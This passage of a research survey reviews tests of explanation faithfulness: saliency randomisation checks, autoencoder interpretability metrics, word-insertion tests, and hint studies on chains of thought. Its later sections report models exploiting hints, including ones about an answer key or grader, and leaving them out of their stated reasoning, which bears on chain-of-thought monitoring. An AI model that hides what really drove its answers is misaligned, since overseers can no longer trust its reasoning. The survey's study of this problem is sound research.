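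They argued that a fair test should include tasks for which the trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one such task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy. With both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, the trained network's heat map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both photographs. In another task, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit had been deleted, and guided backpropagation again gave different maps for the trained and random networks.

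Yona and Greenfeld mostly present example images instead of similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. The examples don't make the method useful on ordinary photographs, though. If the heat map is the same before and after training, an engineer can't use it to learn what training did, even if it is correct both times. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test's condition may be too weak to distinguish between methods, because both methods pass once the task is fair.

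### What survives when only the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argued that a faithful heat map should stay partly the same during cascading randomisation, because the lower layers keep their learned weights. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it. A faithful method must then give the lake's surface a low score before and after the upper layers are randomised.

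Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups of units, equal in number, feed into a unit with random weights, and the activations in one group are at least ten times those in the other. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution will match it at most about 3% of the time.

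Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its output scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) had to adapt the test to a weather model, partly because the model passes the values from six hours earlier directly to its output.

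Binder and colleagues also showed that the test favours noise. SSIM includes the term

(2 × covariance + *C*) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + *C*)

where *C* is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the term is close to zero and the maps count as very different. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which may be part of the reason they did so well.

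In a deletion test that replaced image regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. LRP divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn. These results reverse the ranking from randomisation. But Binder and colleagues acknowledge that deletion tests also have problems, so the conflict doesn't show which ranking is right. Binder and several of these colleagues also helped to invent LRP, which had done poorly under randomisation.

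Binder and colleagues' argument about lower layers is strong for partly randomised networks, but it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation hardly changed when every layer was random. They still accept the basic condition, but say researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the test. The "smooth" version reduces noise by averaging the heat maps for 50 slightly altered copies of each image, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse on it than on the original test, which supports the claim that noise had helped them.

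The "efficient" version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures the complexity of each map by its entropy, which is higher when the pixels' scores are spread more evenly over their range, and calculates

score = (entropy after randomisation − entropy before) / entropy before

In this version of the test, a random network should produce a less informative map, with higher entropy. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the opposite of the 2018 result.

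Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability, from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances and different results after large ones. Averaged over their 16 settings, the original test scored 0.61, and the smooth and efficient versions scored only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.65. The efficient version can also miss changes in an explanation, because entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If randomisation moved all the high scores from the bird to the sky, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score zero, although its explanation had changed completely. In some settings, random attributions scored slightly higher than established methods such as GradCAM.

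The explanations from all ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree after randomisation. All ten, including guided backpropagation, therefore passed by the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend.

Researchers still use the test on new methods, usually with some of these corrections. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity only after randomising every layer, and leaves out SSIM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the maps from SplitLRP, one of its own methods, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The maps from two related methods in the paper changed a great deal. Some similarity is reasonable when the lower layers are intact, but the last layers determine which label the network chooses, so a map that ignores them can't explain why the network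 chose "junco" over "sparrow".

### Random language models and sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied randomisation to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They studied sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that express a model's internal values as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept the model has learned.

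Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A larger language model then wrote a description of each feature based on texts that activated the feature. To score a description, the same model judged whether the words marked in a set of texts fit the description.

In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control where each word got a new random code every time it appeared, so not just any description would score well. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in small models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work had also found a gap in models with a single layer.

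In random models, a feature tended to respond to one word or a few, while in trained models the features became less tied to particular words in later layers. A feature that responds only to "bank" is easy to describe, and a random network can have one because it still processes "bank" differently from other words. The description may be true of the random network, much as both heat maps of a digit may be right. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

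*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the explanation tool and left the language model intact. It froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. These versions did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones at detecting concepts from five features at a time, so success at this task may not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applied the same approach to the scoring of text descriptions, introducing sanity checks for the metrics.

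### What a pass or a failure now means

A method that gives the same explanation after randomisation is no use for finding out what the network learned, provided the test met three conditions: every layer was randomised, the similarity measure kept the signs and left out pixels that always score zero, and the task required the trained network to ignore part of the image. If any condition was not met, the similarity may come from the test. A failure also counts only against uses that depend on training because, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, a map that is the same for random weights may still reveal something about the network's architecture.

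Passing this test is very weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. An engineer could write a program that uses the weights of the bank's model to seed a random-number generator and gives each entry on the form a random score. The program would pass because its scores would change completely with the weights, but the scores would not explain why the bank refused anyone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient.

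Many users of explanations may depend on results like these. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Thirteen had relied on some kind of sanity check to evaluate their explanations, and 15 said one of their main difficulties was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

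## Whether an answer and its written explanation are linked inside the model

Deletion and randomisation tests work well enough on attributions, but written explanations don't assign scores to parts of the input, so they need other tests. Wiegreffe and colleagues based their tests on the modest condition mentioned earlier, that a model's answer and its explanation should be linked inside the model.

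Researchers have worried about models that learn from questions, correct answers and explanations written by people, because nothing in this training requires a model's explanation to draw on how it reached its answer. A large network could learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills. Narang and colleagues, who trained models of this kind, admitted that theirs might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

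An explanation could be true by luck even if nothing inside the model links it to the answer, but people can't rely on a model's explanations in general without that link.

### Predicting the answer from the explanation alone

Researchers already had a remedy that used two models. The first generates an explanation from the question, and the second picks an answer using only the explanation and the answer choices. This is the written version of the selector and predictor described earlier, and it works only if the explanation contains everything needed to answer.

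Explanations often don't make clear what the question was. One question in the data asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Someone who sees only this explanation and the three choices doesn't know what the question asked.

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much the missing question matters. They used two versions of CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, and E-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Both come with explanations written by people. These are the accuracies of models that received the human explanations:

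| | Explanation only | Question and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63% | 80.84% |
| E-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% |

The difference is small on E-SNLI, probably because its creators had asked for explanations that made sense by themselves.

When the two-model design had to write its own explanations, it got 53.47% of the answers right on CoS-E v1.0, compared with 64.84% for a single model that produced both the answer and the explanation. One reason for the lower accuracy is that the first model has to write the explanation before an answer has been chosen, so it must in effect choose one itself, without having learned from the correct answers. As with the selector, the explanation may then not describe the real decision.

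Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore went back to single models and devised two tests of the link. They trained a copy of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on each dataset and ran the tests on these copies.

### Adding noise to the question

The first test is *robustness equivalence*. A language model turns each word of the question into a list of numbers, and the test adds random noise to these numbers. As the noise increases, the answer and the explanation should break down at about the same point:

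| | Explanation stable | Explanation unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stable** | Fits a link | Evidence against a link |
| **Answer unstable** | Evidence against a link | Fits a link |

Changes in the answer are easy to count. To score the explanations, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained two more models to answer the questions, one with explanations and one without:

quality = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question only

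On CoS-E v1.0, the accuracy of the answers fell most sharply when the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20, and the quality of the explanations reached its lowest point at 20. The other two datasets gave similar results. The hamburger question is typical:

| Variance of the noise | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | have fun | "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" |
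| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 20 | Garbled pieces of the question | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 30 | "a indigestion", repeated | None |

If the explanation had broken down before the answer did, that wouldn't quite have proved that the two were unlinked. Picking one of three options is easier than writing a sentence, so noise might damage the explanation first even in a model where they are linked.

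The quality score is a bigger problem because it may largely follow the accuracy of the answers. Even without noise, the model's explanations scored −6.21 on CoS-E v1.0. The model that saw only the question was right 69.16% of the time, and adding the explanations reduced this to about 63%. That is close to the 64.84% accuracy of the model that wrote them, which suggests that the explanations mostly led the model reading them to the same answers, including the wrong ones. If so, when noise makes more answers wrong, the score falls even if every explanation still suits its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that the score mixes up poor explanations with poor answers.

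### Comparing the words that matter

The second test is *feature importance agreement*. It uses gradients to rank the input words twice, once by their importance to the answer and once by their importance to the explanation. It then removes the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words in one ranking, retrains the model as in ROAR, and measures how much worse the other output gets.

Removing the words that mattered most to the explanation lowered answer accuracy more than removing random words did, but less than removing the words that mattered most to the answer. Removing the answer's most important words also damaged the explanations more than removing random words did. Both results held on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues would have accepted a clear effect in one direction as evidence of a link.

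The two rankings can differ considerably and still pass the test. For the hamburger question, the answer depended heavily on the words "have fun" among the choices, while the explanation drew more evenly on the whole input, with more weight on words such as "trying". The rankings also depend on the method used to produce them. Gradient × input did about as well as the plain gradient in a preliminary check, but on average the two methods shared only 17% of the words they ranked in the top tenth. Like ROAR, the test retrains the model, so it doesn't measure the original one.

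### How an unrelated explanation could pass

Both tests look for an association between the answer and the explanation, but two outputs can be associated because they have a common cause. Suppose we trained one model to answer the questions and a separate one to write explanations. Noise that made a question unreadable would make both fail, and the words "hamburger" and "friends" would probably matter to both. The pair might well pass both tests, although neither model had any access to the other. Testing such a pair would have been a useful control. Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained a model that only answers and one that only explains, but they report the tests only for the models that do both. In those models, a shared encoder reads the question, so any noise added there affects both the answer and the explanation.

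The answer and the explanation are linked in these models, which write the answer first and can use it when writing the explanation. When asked where a man would install air conditioning to watch a game, the model answered "house" and explained that a house is the only place that would have it. At a noise level of 20, the answer changed to "movie theatre", and the explanation became "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie". The explanation clearly depends on the answer, but it may not reflect how the model chose that answer, because a model could write sentences like these however it had made the choice.

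Another example passes the noise test even though the explanation gives no reason for the answer. The model was asked what a computer might cause for someone using it to talk to their granddaughter. It answered "stress" (the correct answer was "happiness") and explained that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter". The answer and explanation both stayed much the same up to a noise level of 15 and broke down at 20.

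Feature importance agreement is the better test for a case like the bank's. If the bank's model refused people because of the hour they applied but wrote explanations about debt, different entries on the form would matter to the decision and the explanation. But the test gives one result for a whole dataset, so it could miss a fault that affected only people who apply at night. It also doesn't show how a model uses an entry. Suppose the model refused an applicant because her debts were unusually small, which it treated as a sign of too little credit history, and then wrote that her debts were too high. Her debts would matter to both the decision and the explanation, even though the explanation was false.

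### Testing the score behind the tests

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, examined scores like the one Wiegreffe and colleagues used for the quality of explanations. As a reference, they took an "explanation" that only repeats the model's answer, and they set three conditions for a good score:

1. The reference should score higher than any other explanation, since nothing fits the answer better than the answer itself.
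2. The score should change if the meaning of the reference changes, but not if only its wording does.
3. The reference should score about the same however accurate the model is.

They tried four scores, including one they identify as Wiegreffe and colleagues'. Their version checks whether a reader recovers the answer the model gave rather than the correct answer, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. This score did best overall on the second condition. On the first condition, the reference scored 17.93 and 21.16 on the two versions of CoS-E but averaged −1.70 on E-SNLI, with large differences between runs. So on average, telling the reader the answer on E-SNLI did not help it predict that answer.

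The third condition matters most for the noise test, because noise makes a model less accurate. The reference reveals the answer completely whether the answer is right or wrong, but its score differed by 20 to 28 points between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. This supports the suspicion that part of the fall in quality under noise was a fall in accuracy.

Chan and colleagues blamed the general knowledge that the reading models had acquired before this training, which made it hard to isolate what the explanation contributed. Their alternative, which starts the reading models from random weights, reduced the difference to between 2 and 6 points and raised the reference's score on E-SNLI to 54.77. However, all these scores assume that the reading model reasons like the model under test, which is harder to believe when the reading model starts from random weights.

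Under the first condition, the ideal explanation of "have fun" would be "have fun", which gives no reason. No better score could remove this limit. Chan and colleagues recognise this and recommend that researchers move beyond such scores. They did not evaluate robustness equivalence or feature importance agreement themselves.

### The same result from the opposite design

Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, applied both tests to a model of their own called RExC. It works in five steps:

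1. It selects important parts of the input.
2. It gets related common-sense facts from another model.
3. It selects the relevant facts.
4. It writes an explanation based on these facts and the input.
5. It computes the answer from its internal representation of the explanation, together with the input.

RExC passed both tests on three text tasks and two tasks that combine text with images. On E-SNLI, for example, the answers and the explanations both broke down at a noise level of 25.

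In RExC, the explanation comes before the answer and can influence it, while in Wiegreffe and colleagues' models the order is reversed. Both designs passed, so the tests can't show which output depends on the other. We also can't be sure that RExC's answers depend much on its explanations, because the last step also receives the input and might make little use of the explanation. A more direct test would change only the explanation's representation. Majumder and colleagues came closer to this when they added noise only to the selected facts. The answers and explanations again got worse together, but this could be because the facts influence both.

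### Tests on large language models

T5-Base is now mainly of historical interest. People usually ask a much larger model for an answer and then ask it why, without training it on human explanations of that task. The original worry still applies to these models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models explain themselves by the same process they use to answer, and have no access to information about that process. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) accepts that their explanations may have no relation to the computation behind an answer, and asks whether models can be trained to explain that computation.

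The noise test is harder to use on these models. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, and that removing a comma can change the output. A researcher would have to measure this ordinary variation before attributing any change to the noise.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced CC-SHAP, which uses SHAP to calculate how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It then scores the similarity of the two patterns from −1 to 1. The method doesn't require retraining the model.

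*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* objects that SHAP relies on unnatural inputs, and uses *activation patching* instead:

1. Run the model on the original question and save its internal values.
2. Replace a few words so that the correct answer changes, and run it again.
3. Repeat the second run, but restore one saved value, at one word and one layer.
4. Record how far this raises the probability of the original answer. Do the same for the original explanation.

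Repeating this at every position gives one map for the answer and another for the explanation, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two. The test used Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On a task of spotting statements that defy common sense, the smallest model scored −0.06 before it was tuned for chat and 0.44 afterwards. The untuned version scored 0.82 on CC-SHAP, so the two methods gave conflicting results on whether its answers and explanations had the same basis. Patching is more detailed because it covers the layers as well as the words, but a common cause could still produce a high score, since any text about the question is likely to depend on some of the same words.

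In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models questions that each included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. This made the three models tested (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, although few explanations mentioned the expert. The expert's opinion might still have influenced explanations that didn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models, keeping the answer to be explained the same and changing only the option named by the expert.

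One experiment copied internal values from the answering stage into the explaining stage. This moved the model's prediction of the explanation's next word by 0.194, but values from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting outside values, whatever they contained, so it is little evidence of a link.

In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the model's internal values that encoded which option the expert had named, and found one easily in all three models. Eftekharizadeh then erased it and measured how far the prediction moved towards what it would have been if the expert had named the other option. The largest shift, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.28% of the way. Erasing a random direction had a smaller effect, but erasing a direction found by the same procedure from scrambled labels produced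 61% to 76% of the original effect. The rules set in advance required this control to produce clearly less than half, so the result did not meet them.

None of the three models met the standard. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met it in a version of the test that replaced the encoded option instead of erasing it, but the effect went only about 0.05% of the way, and the replacement changed the model's internal values roughly three times as much as the scrambled control did.

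Eftekharizadeh concludes that a link is "not established" in the first three models, but this does not show that there is none. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt when the model wrote its explanation, so the model could have used it even after the experiment erased the information at one position. These models are small, and changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer.

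The experiment's controls are more valuable than its conclusion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a comparison with random directions alone would have suggested a link, but the comparison with scrambled labels cast doubt on it. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared their results only with the removal of random words, which is a similarly weak control.

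## Planting a reason and seeing whether the explanation reports it

Eftekharizadeh's sentence about the expert changed many answers, but few explanations mentioned it. Several tests of written explanations plant a reason in this way. Researchers make a known change to an input and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the change is one cause of the new answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The bank's earlier check, which changed only the time on a form, becomes such a test if the bank also asks the model for its reasons. If the time changed the decision, an explanation that cited debts but not the time would fail. The test covers only the reasons that researchers think to plant, and an explanation that reports the planted reason may still be false in other ways.

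### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, planted single words and short phrases. In one example, a model must decide whether "A tall person in a suit" follows from a description of a musician in a black suit. It answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When "a suit" is changed to "a blue suit", the answer changes to "contradiction", but the new explanation is "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention the colour.

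Atanasova and colleagues trained copies of T5-Base on E-SNLI, CoS-E, and ComVE, where the task is to choose which of two sentences defies common sense. They built four versions for each dataset, which differed in whether one model or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was written for a particular answer. To find words that changed the answer, they trained another copy of T5-Base to fill gaps in a text to make the text fit a given answer. They used this model to generate four insertions at each of four places in every input, and also tried the same number of random adjectives and adverbs.

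A program then searched each new explanation for the inserted words. This would miss a paraphrase, but one of the researchers checked 800 cases by hand and found none. These are the results for both kinds of insertion together, as ranges over the four versions:

| | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Inputs where the explanation also left it out |
|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 61–67% | 31–37% |
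| CoS-E | 57–67% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 43–52% |

The last column counts an input as a failure if even one of up to 32 insertions led to an omission, so it isn't the proportion of explanations that are unfaithful, and more insertions would have produced a higher figure. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reused the test with 20 insertions per input, written by a GPT model. Because the number of insertions differs, its rates aren't directly comparable.

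Copies of T5-Base had also passed Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests for a link between answer and explanation. The two results are compatible, because an explanation can depend on mostly the same words as the answer and still leave out the word that decided the answer.

An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly. Given "Two women having drinks at the bar", the model correctly said that "Three women are at a bar" was a contradiction. When "together" was added to the second sentence, the model said that it followed from the first and explained that "Two women are three women." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "together". But perhaps the extra word only disrupted the model's comparison of the numbers. If so, the absurd explanation may be a fair description of the mistake. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that such cases are rare but didn't check. They argue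 that the explanation should mention the word anyway, since inserting it changed the answer. This is reasonable if the user wants to know why the model gave this answer rather than the other one, but less so if she wants to know what the model relied on.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues' second test builds a new input from only the reasons stated in the explanation. If those reasons were enough for the original answer, the model should give the same answer again. On ComVE, where a model picks which of two sentences is nonsense, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one model correctly picked the monkey sentence and explained that "Monkeys have short necks." When that explanation replaced the giraffe sentence, the model picked the explanation as nonsense.

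This happened for 23% to 40% of the ComVE explanations. On E-SNLI, most explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so Atanasova and colleagues could use X and Y as the new pair of sentences. This worked for 39% to 45% of the inputs, and 17% to 24% of those failed.

The test has the same weakness as a deletion test, because the rebuilt input is a new question that the model may answer differently. A model that knows little about monkeys may have recognised the giraffe sentence as familiar and chosen the other by elimination. Its explanation would then be unfaithful, as the test implies. But the model may instead have used the fact about short necks the first time and been confused by two sentences about monkeys the second time. The test also needs explanations with a regular structure, so Atanasova and colleagues couldn't apply it to CoS-E.

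### Explanations that mention everything

A model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out this flaw in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They also note that the test counts an insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, because the answer changes, but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

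Their version measures how far each insertion shifts the probabilities of all the possible answers:

shift = ½ × sum of |probability after − probability before|

The score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. For example, the word "joyous", inserted before "horses", shifted the probabilities by 0.7 when a model had to judge whether the horses were scrawny. The explanation was that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny", which would raise the score. If *m* is the proportion of explanations that mention the inserted word, the correlation works out as:

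score = (average shift when mentioned − average shift when not mentioned) / standard deviation of the shifts × √(*m*(1 − *m*))

Suppose four insertions cause shifts of 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The score depends on which of them the explanations mention:

| Insertions mentioned | Score |
|---|---|
| The two with large shifts | 0.94 |
| The largest and one of the smallest | 0.24 |
| The two with small shifts | −0.94 |
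| All four | None, since there is nothing to compare |

A model that repeats its whole input therefore gains nothing, and one that mentions words at random averages zero. To score well, a model has to mention the words that mattered and leave out the rest.

Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 20 solved examples with human explanations. They then inserted random adjectives and adverbs into new questions, keeping the 20% of insertions that another model judged most sensible, and searched each model's explanations for the inserted word or its stem. The results below are for the largest model when it answered before explaining. ECQA is a set of common-sense questions with long explanations.

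| | Changed answers whose explanation left the word out | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result in the first column and the worst in the second. Its explanations repeat large parts of the question, so they usually mention the inserted word whether or not it mattered.

The graded test still only checks which words appear. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation could use the right word in an illogical argument and get full credit. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes a simpler version that records only whether the answer changed. It gives similar results, and an explanation still can't pass by mentioning everything, but it again misses a shift from 1% to 49% that leaves the answer unchanged.

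### Biased prompts

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so we might expect it to include whatever influenced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and biased the prompts. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the solved examples at the start all had the answer (A). Other changes were meant to make the models rely on stereotypes.

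Parcalabescu and Frank describe the procedure in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. A chain of thought failed if the bias changed the answer but the text didn't mention it. A person had to read the text to check this, because a model could acknowledge the bias in many ways. The models often followed the biases but rarely mentioned them.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran a version of this test on 11 open models, with 100 questions from E-SNLI. The pass rates were 1% to 6% for the base versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, 18% to 47% for the chat versions, and 100% for GPT-2. GPT-2, a much weaker model, passed because the suggestions didn't affect its answers. The pass rate therefore counts both answers that the suggestion didn't change and explanations that mentioned the suggestion. Counting only the answers that changed would separate the two.

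They also object that we shouldn't expect a model to report a bias it doesn't recognise. A model might pick (A) more often after a run of (A)s without representing that pattern in any form it could describe. This may be a good reason not to call the model deceptive, but its explanation still leaves out what changed the answer.

### Hints given to reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. It also reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made some models exploit hints more, but they still mentioned doing so in less than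 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5, which were among the leading open models of early 2026. The procedure was:

1. Ask the model one of 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, or GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
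3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Have another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought relies on the hint.

One kind of hint simply moved the wrong answer to position (A). It rarely changed anything, so Young left it out of the main comparison. The other five left 10,276 cases:

| What the hint claimed | Changed answers | Hint acknowledged |
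|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. On average, the hints changed between 20% and 45% of each model's answers, so the test still gave a usable signal on these models, unlike Anthropic's own best evaluations, which the company said had lost theirs.

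These rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues', but this doesn't show that reasoning has become more faithful. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge probably used a looser standard, and the model may have been updated. The rates may also be high because all the hints were wrong. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

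The study has no control for answers that would have changed anyway. A small change to a prompt can change a model's answer to a hard question, and some of the new answers will match the hint by chance. In such cases the hinted answer did not influence the model, but the test counts the explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning it. Adding an irrelevant sentence to some of the questions would have shown how often this happens.

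Young also used keyword searches to compare the chains of thought with the final answers that users see. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

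### What counts as a mention

It is easy to check whether an explanation contains the inserted word "blue", but harder to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a professor's opinion. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of deciding this, using the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then asked a panel of three language models about the cases it had missed. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

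| Hint | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Professor | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tag | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Young gives an overall rate of 74.4% for the word search alone, but the separate figures for the five hints imply about 82%, so one of these must be wrong.

The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the search and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

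The biggest disagreement was about the professor. A typical chain of thought mentions that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and reports also arriving at B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason and the professor's view as a coincidence. Among the professor cases, the search and panel alone accepted 883, and Sonnet alone accepted two.

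Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's question seems better for judging faithfulness. The model gave a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so the opinion very probably changed the answer, and a text that treats it as incidental is misleading. A bare mention may still be enough for someone who monitors the reasoning and only needs to know that a hint was present.

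Sonnet's verdicts may still be inaccurate. In one of Young's examples, it generously counted the phrase "expected format" as a reference to the tag containing the answer. The panel was given at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, perhaps a thousand tokens, while half of OLMo-3-7B's were longer than 3,818 tokens. Young had no human labels to check any of the judges against. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a smaller study, did check its judge, which agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time. Errors in a fifth of cases could easily change the ranking of models whose rates are a few points apart.

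### Leaving out a cause and stating a false one

Suppose the bank changes the time on an application from 14:00 to 01:40, and its model now rejects the applicant and gives her high debts as the reason. The model may apply a stricter debt limit at night, in which case her debts are a real reason and the explanation is true but incomplete. Or it may reject everyone at night, which would make the explanation false. The explanation fails the test in either case because it leaves out the hour. The bank could tell the two cases apart by lowering the debts on the 01:40 application and checking whether the model still rejects it.

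Under Matton's definition, which counts omissions, the explanation is unfaithful in both cases. Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have mistaken incompleteness for unfaithfulness. They argue that a network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave something out. Atanasova and colleagues conceded something similar about their own test.

Zaman and Srivastava gave hints to three small models (two versions of Llama 3 and one of Gemma 3) on three sets of questions. In every setting, at least 80% of the changed answers came with a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint. They then ran two other tests on these chains of thought. The first replaced the chain of thought with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in some. The second trained the model to forget one step of the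 reasoning at a time, and checked whether this changed the answer that the model gave without writing any reasoning. For the smaller Llama model, at least half of the chains of thought that they could test had a step that changed this answer when forgotten.

These results show that some of the text was connected to the answer, but they don't show that it was accurate. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for B, and the argument leads it to answer B, deleting the argument may well change the answer. Zaman and Srivastava report evidence that hints do sometimes affect answers through the reasoning in this way. But someone who reads the argument would still not learn why the model argued for B.

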